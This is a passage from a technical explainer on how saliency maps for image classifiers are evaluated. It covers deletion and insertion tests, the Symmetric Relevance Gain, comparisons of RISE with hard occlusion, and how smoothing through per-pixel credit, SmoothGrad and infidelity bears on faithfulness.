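| 1 | door, road, sky | 0.5 | wheel, door, road | 0.9 |
| 2 | road, sky | 0.2 | wheel, door | 0.8 |
| 3 | sky | 0.1 | wheel | 0.5 |
| 4 | none | 0 | none | 0 |

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips below them. Each strip is 0.25 wide, so the area for the most important first is

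0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0/2) = 0.3125

and the area for the least important first is

0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0/2) = 0.6625.

The first number is the deletion score. Subtracting it from the second gives the Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG), here 0.6625 − 0.3125 = 0.35. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) proposed SRG, which should depend less on the fill than either area alone. The reversed map, with the sky on top, would get −0.35. Random orders average zero because reversing a random order gives another random order.

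A small error in the ranking has a small effect. Suppose a second map puts the door above the wheel. Only one point on each curve changes. The score with just the door hidden replaces 0.5 in the first curve, and the score with just the door visible replaces 0.5 in the second. If those scores are 0.7 and 0.3, the deletion score rises to 0.3625, the area under the second curve falls to 0.6125, and the SRG drops from 0.35 to 0.25.

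Papers compute the area in different ways. Pihlgren and Främling take the plain average of ten scores, from the intact photo to the fully hidden one. In the four-patch example, plain averages of the five scores would be 0.34 and 0.62, and the SRG would be 0.28 instead of 0.35. With ten scores, the plain average gives an SRG exactly one tenth smaller than the trapezoid rule. The choice of rule can't change which method ranks first within a study, but it is one reason to avoid comparing SRG values between studies.

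### Insertion with the same fill

Insertion sounds like deletion in reverse, but it isn't. Once insertion has restored the k most important patches, those k are visible and the fill covers the rest. Hiding the least important patches first produces exactly the same photo after n − k steps, where n is the number of patches. If both procedures use the same fill, then

insertion score after k steps = least-important-first score after n − k steps.

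The insertion curve is therefore the least-important-first curve read backwards. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) notes this equivalence in its catalogue of evaluation measures. In the example, the insertion curve runs 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, and the area under it is again 0.6625.

By contrast, ordinary deletion leaves the least important patches visible. Apart from the intact photo and the fully hidden one, the two tests never show the model the same image, so a map can do well on one and badly on the other. Two maps of the four-cell photo from the previous section illustrate this. Cells A and B each contain a wheel, C and D are irrelevant, and the score is either 0.9 or 0.1. One map ranks both wheels first (A, B, C, D), while the other ranks the second wheel last (A, C, D, B).

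| Model and map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either wheel is enough: A, B, C, D | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Either wheel is enough: A, C, D, B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both wheels needed: A, B, C, D | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Both wheels needed: A, C, D, B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

If either wheel is enough for the model, only deletion can detect that the second map has missed a wheel. Restoring A immediately raises the score to 0.9, but in deletion the score stays high until B is hidden. If the model needs both wheels, only insertion can show that B matters too, because hiding A makes the score collapse whatever is hidden next. This is a good reason to run both tests, or to use the SRG, which separates the two maps in both cases.

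Hiding the least influential pixels first is equivalent to the RISE paper's insertion test, and hiding the most influential first is equivalent to its deletion test, but only when the fill is the same. Pihlgren and Främling describe them as equivalent, which is true of the order in which pixels are hidden, but RISE's insertion test uses a blur and its deletion test a constant. Subtracting RISE's published deletion score from its insertion score therefore doesn't give an SRG, because the difference also includes the effect of changing the fill.

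More recent studies often use the same fill for both tests. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same grey for deletion and insertion, and *Soft Local Completeness* sets pixels to zero in both. The latter also reports "positive" and "negative" perturbation, which black out the most relevant and the least relevant pixels first, respectively. These tests cover only 5% to 95% of the pixels but should otherwise nearly duplicate deletion and insertion, so a method that wins on all four measures has won on roughly two independent ones.

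Such overlaps are easy to miss because the same test has several names. Deleting the most important pixels first is also called pixel flipping, positive perturbation, MoRF (most relevant first) or MIF (most influential first). Deleting the least important pixels first is also called negative perturbation, LeRF (least relevant first) or LIF (least influential first).

### What the ranking leaves out

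Both tests use a map only to sort the pixels. A map that gives the wheel, door, road and sky the values 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 gets the same score as one that gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first map implies that almost everything depends on the wheel, and the second implies that importance declines evenly. At least one of them must be misleading, but the tests can't show which. Squaring every positive value in a map or stretching its colours also leaves the score unchanged. Smoothing a map can change its score only if it changes the order of the pixels.

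The sign of a pixel's value also affects the tests only through the ranking. Some methods give a negative value to a pixel that counts against the class. Such a pixel ranks below irrelevant ones, so deletion removes it last. A gradient map that keeps only magnitudes may rank the same pixel near the top. If hiding it raises the class score, the deletion score gets worse, even though the map correctly marked the pixel as having a strong influence.

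Pixels with equal values need a tie-breaking rule. Suppose a method divides a 224×224 photo into a 7×7 grid and gives all 1,024 pixels in a cell the same value. Each of Pihlgren and Främling's steps hides a ninth of the photo, or nearly five and a half cells, so most steps end partway through a cell, with only some of its tied pixels hidden. Pihlgren and Främling break ties with an arbitrary but fixed order. A row-by-row order would hide a strip at the top of the cell, whereas a random order would hide pixels scattered across it, so the same map could get a different score in each case.

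Ties matter when comparing hard and soft masks because per-pixel credit gives the pixels within a cell different values, which removes most ties. If per-pixel credit raises a method's score, part of the gain could come from ordering the pixels in each cell from the more important side instead of arbitrarily. That would still improve the ranking, but it wouldn't require the individual pixel values to be accurate.

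### The choices a tester has to make

Two people can run "the deletion test" on the same maps and model and get different results, because the test has several settings that its name doesn't specify.

- The fill can be a constant, a blur, random values or an inpainted guess. Samek and colleagues repeated each run ten times to average out the randomness of theirs, which a constant fill makes unnecessary.
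- The step can be a single 9×9 region, as in the work of Samek and colleagues, or a fixed share of the pixels, such as the 5% in *Soft Local Completeness*. Larger steps save model runs but leave fewer points on the curve.
- The score can be a probability or a raw output. Suppose the raw outputs are 8 for "car" and 2 for its only rival, which gives "car" a probability of 0.998. If hiding the wheel lowers the raw output for "car" to 5, it has lost more than a third of its value, but the probability is still 0.953.
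- The class can be the one the model predicted or the true one. They differ only when the model is wrong. Samek and colleagues used the predicted class, so they didn't need labels for their test photos, while *Soft Local Completeness* reports results for both.
- The tester can use the full curve or only an early part of it, such as the first 30%. The early part concentrates on the pixels that a reader of the map would notice, but it gives no credit for ranking the rest correctly.

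The point at which the test stops can decide which method ranks highest. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photo. In the experiments of *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, it produced by far the steepest fall at first, but its curve later levelled off. A tester who stops early will therefore rate it more highly than one who continues to the end.

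A tester could exploit this freedom to favour a particular method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats this as an attack on the evaluation and shows, on several datasets and for several explanation methods, that seemingly innocent changes of settings can greatly alter the outcome. It recommends ranking methods across many settings. A simpler precaution is to fix the settings before looking at the scores. This prevents testers from choosing settings by their results, deliberately or accidentally, but doesn't show that the chosen settings are good.

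### Close relatives

Average drop uses the map's values as well as their order. The software scales the map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the photo by it and runs the model once on the result. If the score falls from Y to O, the drop is 100 × (Y − O) / Y per cent, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is a drop of 33 per cent. A rise counts as zero. Average drop is the mean over all photos, and lower is better. This takes little computation, but a map that gives every pixel the value 1 leaves the photo unchanged and so gets a drop of zero, the best possible result, even though it contains no information. Average drop therefore needs to be paired with a second measure that penalises maps for marking too much.

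The accuracy information curve and the softmax information curve resemble the insertion test. *Soft Local Completeness* describes them as starting from a fully blurred photo and sharpening the regions that the map marks as important. The horizontal axis shows the photo's information content, estimated from its compressed file size, instead of the fraction of pixels restored. The vertical axis shows the model's accuracy for the first curve and a measure based on its softmax output for the second.

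Changing the horizontal axis probably affects smooth and speckled maps differently. A thousand sharp pixels scattered over a blurred photo should take up more space in a compressed file than a thousand in one block, because each isolated pixel differs from its neighbours. A speckled map would therefore use more information than a smooth one to restore the same number of pixels.

### Models that write text

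A model that answers questions about a photo in sentences has no fixed list of classes, so a tester needs a substitute for the class score. For a single word, an easy substitute is the probability the model gives that word, based on the photo and the words before it. Petsiuk and colleagues used this probability to make RISE maps for a captioning model, and got separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the same caption.

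In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested maps for whole responses from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that produces text from images and text. They kept the original response fixed and measured how its probability changed as they altered the photo. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability based on the altered photo and the preceding tokens. The log-likelihood ℓ is the mean of the logarithms of these probabilities.

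Many tokens are easy to predict from the words before them, so ℓ can stay fairly high even without a photo. Gong and colleagues therefore rescaled it using the blank image and the original photo as reference points. On a scale from 0 to 100, this amounts to

score = 100 × (ℓ(altered photo) − ℓ(blank image)) / (ℓ(original photo) − ℓ(blank image)).

A score of 100 means that the response is as probable with the altered photo as with the intact one, and 0 means that it is no more probable than with a blank image. Scores were reported after 5, 15 and 30% of the pixels were deleted, and after the same percentages were inserted onto a blank canvas, with 1,000 images from each of three datasets.

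On photos from COCO Caption, their own fast method of making maps had the best deletion scores of the seven methods they compared: 71.0, 59.5 and 50.3 at the three percentages. The insertion results were less clear. With 5% of the pixels restored, every method scored between −0.12 and 0.06, so those scores hardly distinguish them. At 15%, a rival method, TAM, led by 23.5 to 14.4, and at 30% the top three methods were within half a point of each other.

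On another dataset, OpenPSG, all seven methods had negative insertion scores at 5%, ranging from −2.7 to −11.8. This means the model's original response was less probable with the 5% of the photo ranked most important visible than with nothing visible. By 30%, all the scores were positive. A few fragments on a blank canvas may suggest a different scene from the photo's, much as an oval patch can suggest a balloon. If so, the earliest insertion scores partly measure how misleading the fragments are.

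## Do soft random masks score higher than hard occlusion, and which ingredient is responsible?

In the paper that introduced RISE, it beat sliding-window occlusion on both deletion and insertion. Later experiments suggest that most of the advantage comes from hiding regions in random combinations and from running the model thousands of times. Per-pixel credit adds a little. It is still unclear whether the soft borders help, because the experiments that changed them also changed something else.

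### The original comparison

Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on the ImageNet validation photos. One, LIME, divides a photo into superpixels (groups of similar neighbouring pixels), hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the class score based on which superpixels are visible.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
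|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

On ResNet50, RISE's deletion score was 24% lower than the sliding window's (lower is better) and its insertion score was 10% higher. RISE's scores barely varied over three runs, so the random choice of masks doesn't explain the gap.

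We can't credit the soft masks with this result, because the two methods also differ in how much of the photo they hide and in how they combine and place the hidden regions. RISE also used about 18 times as many runs.

LIME is an intermediate case because it hides random combinations of regions without softening their borders. With 1,000 runs per photo on ResNet50, it closed about 60% of the gap between the sliding window and RISE on deletion and half of the gap on insertion. On VGG16, it closed about 80% on deletion and a third on insertion. LIME differs in other ways too, such as using superpixels that follow the contents of the photo, but a method evidently doesn't need soft borders to get a good part of RISE's advantage.

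The insertion result has also proved hard to reproduce. Sakowicz reran RISE on all 50,000 validation photos with the published settings. His deletion scores were somewhat better than the published ones, at 0.0988 for ResNet50 and 0.0880 for VGG16. But his insertion scores were much lower, at 0.6582 and 0.5971, and the ResNet50 score is slightly below the sliding window's published score. Sakowicz ruled out several causes, including the lower numerical precision of his runs, but never found the actual cause.

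Both insertion scores fell by almost the same amount, about 0.069, which suggests a difference in the test itself, perhaps in how strongly it blurs the starting image. If so, the sliding window's score would probably have fallen too. Sakowicz didn't rerun the sliding window, so his results neither confirm nor refute RISE's lead on insertion.

### Taking the methods apart

The most thorough attempt to separate the ingredients is the study by Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations*, the first version of the work described earlier. They split each method into interchangeable parts and tested the combinations:

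- The regions came from a 7×7 grid or from SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour into about 49 segments. Bilinear interpolation or a Gaussian blur softened the masks on the grid, and a Gaussian blur softened the SLIC masks.
- The sampling scheme decided which regions to hide in each run, and the number of runs ranged from about 50 to 8,000.
- The credit formula turned the scores into one importance value per region.
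- Each map came in two versions. In one, every pixel of a region got the region's value. In the other, the pixels got per-pixel credit.

This makes 102 combinations of regions, sampling and formula, or 306 across the three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). Pihlgren and Främling scored the maps by SRG on 1,000 photos, one from each ImageNet class. They multiply SRG by 100, so 25.6 in their tables means 0.256. Each figure below is an average over all parts left unspecified.

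### Random combinations and the number of runs

Sampling made the biggest difference. These are the results with RISE's credit formula, the average score when a region is visible:

| What each run hides | About 50 runs | 400 runs | 4,000 or 8,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 13.3 | | |
| All regions but one | 14.9 | | |
| A few regions, or all but a few | 13.3 | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| A random half of the regions | 16.0 | 22.9 | 25.6 |

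Random masks with thousands of runs scored 25.6, almost twice as much as hiding one region at a time, but they used 80 to 160 times as many runs. With about 50 runs each, the gap shrinks to 2.7 points, or to 1.1 points when the alternative is showing one region at a time instead of hiding one.

Extra runs alone are not enough. The third row of the table shows the result for a scheme that Pihlgren and Främling call entropic sampling, which starts with masks that hide nothing or everything, then hides one region or all but one, then two or all but two, and so on. With 49 regions there are 1,176 possible pairs and 18,424 triples, so even 8,000 masks don't get beyond three hidden or three visible regions. Entropic sampling scored 17.8, while random masks scored 25.6 with the same number of runs.

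A likely reason is that most entropic masks are uninformative. If a mask hides only three regions, redundant evidence in the rest of the photo keeps the score high whichever three they are. If it shows only three regions, the score will often be close to zero, again regardless of which three. When a mask hides about half of the photo, revealing one more wheel or ear can change the model's answer.

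So the effect of adding runs depends partly on the random combinations. Hiding one region at a time leaves nothing new to try after 49 runs. A sliding window can use more runs because its patches overlap, but Pihlgren and Främling did not include one. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how hard occlusion would score with 8,000 runs, and a fair comparison with soft random masks would need that result.

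Random masks can also do badly when there are few runs. With 50 random masks and either LIME's or SHAP's credit formula, the score was 6.8, about half the score from hiding one region at a time. Both formulas fit a linear model with one weight per region plus a constant. That makes about 50 unknowns for 50 runs, so the model can overfit the sample.

### Per-pixel credit and the shape of the regions

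Per-pixel credit improved the average score in all 15 combinations of region type and credit formula that Pihlgren and Främling report. The table shows the results for RISE's formula, averaged over all the sampling schemes, and for schemes that hide or show one region at a time. (The last two columns come from CIU, a formula that they used only with those schemes. All five formulas scored the same there.)

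| Regions and softening | All schemes, whole-region credit | All schemes, per-pixel credit | One at a time, whole-region credit | One at a time, per-pixel credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, bilinear | 15.9 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 14.1 |
| Grid, Gaussian | 15.8 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| SLIC, Gaussian | 18.0 | 18.8 | 15.7 | 16.8 |

On a grid, per-pixel credit added about 2 points with RISE's formula and somewhat more with the one-at-a-time schemes. Anyone who uses occlusion on a coarse grid could adopt it without extra runs of the model, since it only changes how the scores are processed afterwards.

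Replacing the grid with SLIC segments helped about as much. SLIC with whole-region credit scored 18.0, slightly above the grid with per-pixel credit at 17.8. In the one-at-a-time schemes, SLIC with whole-region credit scored 15.7 against 14.4. Per-pixel credit also added less to SLIC than to the grid. This is probably because, as Pihlgren and Främling suggest, SLIC already puts its boundaries in better places. A grid line can cut through a dog's ear, and per-pixel credit partly corrects for this by changing the importance gradually across the line.

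Some of the gain from per-pixel credit may come from breaking ties between pixels of equal value. A simple check would be to grade maps that keep the whole-region ranking and use per-pixel credit only to order the pixels within each region. If those maps gained as much, the improvement would have little to do with shading importance across borders. Pihlgren and Främling warn that the gain might exist only in the metric and make no difference to people who use the maps.

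### The credit formula

The credit formula made little difference here, although papers usually present it as the main contribution of a new method. With thousands of random masks, LIME's formula scored 25.8, RISE's 25.6 and SHAP's 24.0. SHAP weights the runs so that the fitted values approach Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Prediction difference analysis (PDA), which subtracts the average score with a region hidden from the score of the whole photo, also got 25.6. PDA and RISE had equal scores at every number of random masks, as expected of two formulas that rank regions identically in the limit.

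Pihlgren and Främling's averages support a weaker claim than their conclusion that per-pixel credit matters much more than the choice of formula. On a grid, per-pixel credit added 1.4 to 2.1 points to the four formulas that they used with every sampling scheme, while the best and worst of those formulas were 1.2 to 1.4 points apart. With SLIC, per-pixel credit added only 0.5 to 0.8 points and the formulas were about 1 point apart, so the formula mattered slightly more. Much of the spread between formulas comes from conditions in which one of them breaks down, such as LIME's with 50 random masks, so someone who can run thousands of random masks can more or less ignore the choice of formula.

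### No hard-edged control

The study's first title says that smooth-edged perturbations improve explanations, but the experiment doesn't test this, because none of the 306 combinations shows the model a sharp border. Pihlgren and Främling softened the masks in every pipeline before showing the photos to the model, so the two versions of each map rest on the same model outputs and differ only in how the software assigns credit.

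They later renamed the study *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, and added in the rest of the title that both matter more than the choice of method. The new title is closer to what they found, provided that "smoothing" means per-pixel credit. Sampling had the largest effect, but it isn't in either title.

The missing control also changes how we should read the score of 13.3 for hiding one region at a time. This looks like a result for hard occlusion, but it comes from soft masks, and a soft mask over a single grid cell hides surprisingly little. At a horizontal distance of u cell widths and a vertical distance of v cell widths from the centre of the cell, bilinear interpolation leaves a brightness of

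1 − (1 − u)(1 − v).

Only the exact centre of a lone hidden cell is fully hidden. With the Gaussian blur that Pihlgren and Främling used, even the centre keeps about a fifth of its brightness.

Networks can make good use of dimmed pixels. Sakowicz dimmed 50 photos evenly and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough to restore the top class in 90% of cases. If we take 40% as a rough threshold, the mask effectively hides the points where (1 − u)(1 − v) is more than 0.6. Their total area is

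4 × (0.4 − 0.6 × ln(1/0.6)) ≈ 0.37 cells.

So a soft mask over one cell effectively hides a little over a third of a cell, whereas a hard patch hides all of it. The threshold is crude, because a dim patch in a bright photo differs from a photo that is dim all over. Still, hard occlusion on the same grid might well have scored more than 13.3. This problem should be smaller for random masks, since neighbouring hidden cells overlap and darken the area between them.

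### Changing how soft the border is

Sakowicz came closest to testing softness directly. His method, VRISE, replaces RISE's square cells with Voronoi cells. It scatters random points over the photo and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which divides the photo into irregular polygons. It then draws the masks at full resolution and blurs them with a Gaussian filter. In RISE, the width of the fade depends on the size of the grid cells, but VRISE lets the user set fade width and cell size separately.

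He tried seven blur strengths, from 0.1, which leaves the borders practically sharp, to 18. A strength of 9 is closest to RISE's bilinear fade for a 49-cell mask. He also varied the number of cells, the share of visible cells and the number of Voronoi patterns, which gave 2,352 combinations, each with 5,000 masks on ResNet50.

Moderate blur worked best. Mask borders somewhat sharper than RISE's improved the deletion and insertion scores and made the pixel rated most important more likely to fall on the object. With almost no blur, the scores got worse and repeated runs agreed less with each other. Strong blur also made the results worse. Sakowicz had made the blur strength adjustable only because his masks required a different kind of smoothing, and he was surprised to find that it mattered more than the Voronoi cells.

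He ran this experiment on only two photos, one with a single object of each class and one with several. Changing the blur moved the deletion and insertion scores by a standard deviation of 0.083 on the photo with several objects but only 0.018 on the other, where the share of visible cells mattered more. Two photos are enough to show that softness can matter, but not how soft a mask should be.

Blurring a mask in this experiment also changes both the photos that the model receives and the way the credit spreads. The effect of blur depends on the share of visible cells too. On insertion, weak blur did slightly worse than strong blur when few cells were visible but much better when most were. Sakowicz's explanation is that soft borders leave dim pixels that the network can still use, so softening a mask partly means hiding less of the photo.

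An experiment could separate these effects by drawing one set of random masks and making a hard and a soft version of each. The model would score the photo under both versions, and the software would build two maps from each set of scores, one with hard credit and one with soft credit, to cover all four combinations. With 8,000 masks, this takes 16,000 runs per photo, twice the computation of ordinary RISE. The hard masks would need to hide about as much usable detail as the soft ones, or the comparison would again mix softness with the amount hidden. Neither Sakowicz nor Pihlgren and Främling ran this experiment.

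### Irregular cells and moving borders

For a larger test, Sakowicz set VRISE's blur to match RISE's and ran both methods on all 50,000 validation photos.

| Network and method | Deletion | Insertion | Most important pixel inside a box around the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, RISE | 0.0988 | 0.6582 | 87.3% |
| ResNet50, VRISE | 0.0917 | 0.6659 | 86.0% |
| VGG16, RISE | 0.0880 | 0.5971 | 86.0% |
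| VGG16, VRISE | 0.0807 | 0.6043 | 84.5% |

VRISE's deletion scores were 7 to 8% better than RISE's and its insertion scores about 1% better, but its maps pointed at the object slightly less often. These gains are small, given that VRISE changes the shape of every cell, and they may not be entirely due to the new shape. VRISE also divides each mask's score by the share of the photo that the mask actually left visible, whereas RISE divides by the expected share.

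Irregular cells helped most when the cells were large. In a test on 200 photos with half the cells visible, VRISE improved the deletion score from 0.126 to 0.109 with 16 cells but only from 0.093 to 0.090 with 81. A coarse square grid can't fit closely around an object, which leaves more room for improvement.

VRISE also provides some evidence on the random shifts, which Pihlgren and Främling had to leave out. It switches between many Voronoi patterns instead of using shifts. With five patterns or fewer, the maps were clearly worse, and the method needed about 100 patterns to match RISE. Using more than that made almost no difference.

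The reason seems to be what Sakowicz calls feature slicing. If a border always cuts through the same object, the object rarely appears whole in the model's input, and both halves look unimportant. He demonstrated this on a photo of several goldfish, starting with cells that each contained one whole fish. When he added a border through the most important fish, a different fish ranked first in the map, although the photo and model were the same. Moving the borders between runs spreads this effect across the image, and it works just as well for hard borders as for soft ones. A sliding window does something similar by moving in small steps.

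### A hard-edged method that keeps up with RISE

Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, showed that hard patches can do much better if the software chooses them well. Their method, Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe), works from large patches to small ones:

1. Cover the photo with large overlapping patches. Hide one patch at a time by replacing it with its own average colour, and record the drop in the class score.
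2. Add each drop to the map over the area of its patch, counting a rise as zero.
3. Keep only the areas where the map reaches at least the midpoint between its lowest and highest values.
4. Cover those areas with patches half as wide and repeat, until the patches are about four pixels wide or no area passes the threshold.

HiPe therefore uses its runs on the parts of the photo that matter. It took less than a second per photo, while RISE took about 25 seconds. Cooper and colleagues compared the two methods using a ResNet50 network and 1,000 random photos from each of two collections.

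| Photos and method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, HiPe | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| COCO, RISE | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| VOC, HiPe | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| VOC, RISE | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

HiPe beat RISE on insertion and lost to it on deletion by about the same amount. So a method that uses only hard patches, one at a time, can roughly match RISE with far fewer runs. This is evidence that a good score doesn't require soft random masks, and it suggests that the fixed 64-pixel window in the original comparison was a weak example of hard occlusion.

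Cooper and colleagues also tried softening HiPe's patches by bilinear interpolation, as RISE does, and found that performance fell slightly. They suspect that people favour smooth masks and maps because they look nicer, not because they explain more. This is the most direct comparison of hard and soft masks within one method, but they give no figures for it, and softening the masks changes how HiPe assigns credit to pixels as well as how it alters the photos. A soft border also makes a small patch hide even less, which could particularly hurt HiPe because its final patches are four pixels wide.

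Like ordinary occlusion, HiPe can miss redundant evidence, such as two wheels when the model needs only one of them. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this and note that RISE can detect such cases with enough masks. This may be why RISE did better on deletion, the test that penalizes maps for missing redundant evidence.

### Newer networks and a method trained on the test

Nearly all of this evidence comes from AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, convolutional networks from 2012 to 2015. RISE still does well on VGG16 and ResNet50 but does worse on newer networks. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photos with four networks. Two of the networks, a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, were more recent. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that, like a transformer, starts by dividing the photo into patches. The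 table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for four of the methods.

| Network | RISE | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated gradients | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.313 | 0.395 |
| ResNet50 | 0.568 | 0.484 | 0.397 | 0.607 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.253 | 0.321 | 0.332 | 0.468 |
| ViT | 0.336 | 0.254 | 0.456 | 0.506 |

RISE came first on VGG16 and second on ResNet50. On ConvNeXt it was seventh of nine, and on the vision transformer sixth of eight.

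Ra-NEM, Møller and colleagues' own method, trains a second network to produce maps that do well on the insertion and deletion tests. The area under an insertion curve is essentially the average class score over every number of visible pixels. Training therefore picks a few random numbers k for each photo, shows the classifier only the k pixels the map ranks highest, and adjusts the second network to raise the resulting score. Training took about 12 minutes for ResNet50, after which each map took 0.003 seconds, compared with about 9 seconds for RISE.

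Ra-NEM was trained to maximise the quantity that the test measures, so its scores are not independent evidence that its maps are more faithful. They are more useful for estimating how much the other methods could improve. On ResNet50, Ra-NEM beat RISE by only 0.039, so RISE may be fairly close to the best achievable score there, but on ConvNeXt the gap was 0.215. Ra-NEM's training uses no soft masks. Each pixel is either fully visible or fully replaced, as in the tests, so a method can score highly without soft masks.

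Møller and colleagues suggest that smoothing explains why RISE does well on some networks and badly on others. Maps with broad, connected regions might suit VGG16 and ResNet50 but misrepresent networks that process the photo in patches. This explanation fits the results for ViT, where the speckled maps of integrated gradients beat those of both RISE and Grad-CAM++, which also produces smooth maps. It fits less well for ConvNeXt, where Grad-CAM++ came within 0.011 of integrated gradients.

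Sampling noise could be part of the problem instead. If a newer network stays confident under most masks, as Xie and colleagues found for vision transformers, its confidence differs little between RISE's masks, and uneven coverage can obscure those differences. Running RISE with the coverage correction, or with several times as many masks, would help distinguish the two explanations, because either change would reduce noise without removing the problems from smoothing.

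Whether RISE beats integrated gradients on ConvNeXt also depends on the fill. The scores in the table use a blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, as in the original RISE tests, and integrated gradients scores higher (0.332 to 0.253). Møller and colleagues also graded the ConvNeXt maps with the same fill in both tests, and RISE then scored higher with zeros (0.267 to 0.191), noise (0.266 to 0.138) and a blur (0.198 to 0.160). Ra-NEM beat both methods in every case, so RISE still leaves a lot of room for improvement on ConvNeXt.

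None of the nine methods used hard occlusion with a sliding patch or with HiPe's hierarchy, so RISE's decline on newer networks doesn't show that hard masks would do better there. They might have declined just as much.

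## Does making a map smoother make it truer to the model?

Smoothing sometimes makes a map truer to the model, depending on what gets smoothed. Averaging a gradient map over slightly altered copies of a photo can make it better at predicting how the model responds to large changes. Requiring a mask to be smooth makes it harder to produce convincing evidence for a class that the model rejected. But smoothing can also erase detail that the model uses.

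### Two explanations for speckle

Gradient maps usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is accurate even though it looks bad, or the raw gradient may be a poor measure of importance.

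They suspected the second, because the gradient can change sharply over tiny distances. To show this, they took a photo, added noise too faint to see, and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated widely. If a pixel's derivative can differ greatly between images that look identical, its exact value for the original photo may mean little.

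SmoothGrad therefore makes a gradient map for each of n noisy copies and averages them:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + εᵢ)

where M is the gradient map and each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's values across different copies of the image and, unlike a blur, never mixes neighbouring pixels. A lone pixel that matters in every copy therefore stays sharp.

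Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. In 200 random photos, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than raw gradients, meaning the highlights fell on the object and not the background. This comparison tests plausibility, and it has the same problem as grading the car's map against a box.

### Small changes and large ones

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which averaging makes a map more faithful. A function of two inputs, a and b, alternates between narrow strips where only a affects its value and strips where only b does. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the function equals 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), so b appears irrelevant. But raising b to 15.9 raises the function to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts a rise of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

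The raw gradient is still accurate for small changes. If b rises by only 0.05, the function stays at 16, but the averaged gradient predicts a small rise. People who read saliency maps usually care about large changes, such as hiding a wheel, so the averaged gradient is probably more useful to them. The sharp fluctuations were still a real property of the function, not an error in computing the gradient.

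The average gradient that SmoothGrad computes over noisy copies of a photo is also the gradient of the average score over those copies. With unlimited copies, its map is therefore the exact gradient of a different model, one that adds noise to each photo many times and averages the scores. How well the map describes the original model depends on how similarly the two models behave, and they tend to differ more as the noise increases.

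### A measure that smoothing can improve

Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the average squared error when a map predicts changes in the score:

INFD(Φ) = E[ ( I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

Here Φ is the map, x is the photo and I is a random alteration, given as the amount to subtract from each pixel. The product I·Φ multiplies each pixel's alteration by its importance and adds up the results, which gives the drop in score that the map predicts. The rest of the formula is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. Unlike the deletion score, infidelity depends on the map's values as well as their order, although Yeh and colleagues first multiply each map by the constant that gives it the lowest infidelity.

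Finding the map with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares problem, like fitting a regression line. Setting the derivative with respect to Φ to zero gives

E[I Iᵀ] · Φ = E[ I · (f(x) − f(x − I)) ].

Now let IG(I) be the average gradient along the straight line from the altered photo to the original, as in integrated gradients. Adding up the slope along a path gives the total change, so I·IG(I) = f(x) − f(x − I). Substituting this and solving for Φ gives the best map:

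Φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ · E[ I Iᵀ · IG(I) ]

The formula requires alterations varied enough for the inverse to exist. The result is a weighted average of gradient maps, with I Iᵀ in place of SmoothGrad's Gaussian weights. The best map is therefore smoothed in the sense that it averages over alterations of the photo, but the formula does not make neighbouring pixels similar.

The theorem also leaves the choice of alterations to the user. The best map is the raw gradient if the alterations are tiny changes to single pixels, and ordinary occlusion with a one-pixel patch if they remove one pixel at a time. Smoothing helps only with alterations whose effects the raw gradient predicts badly.

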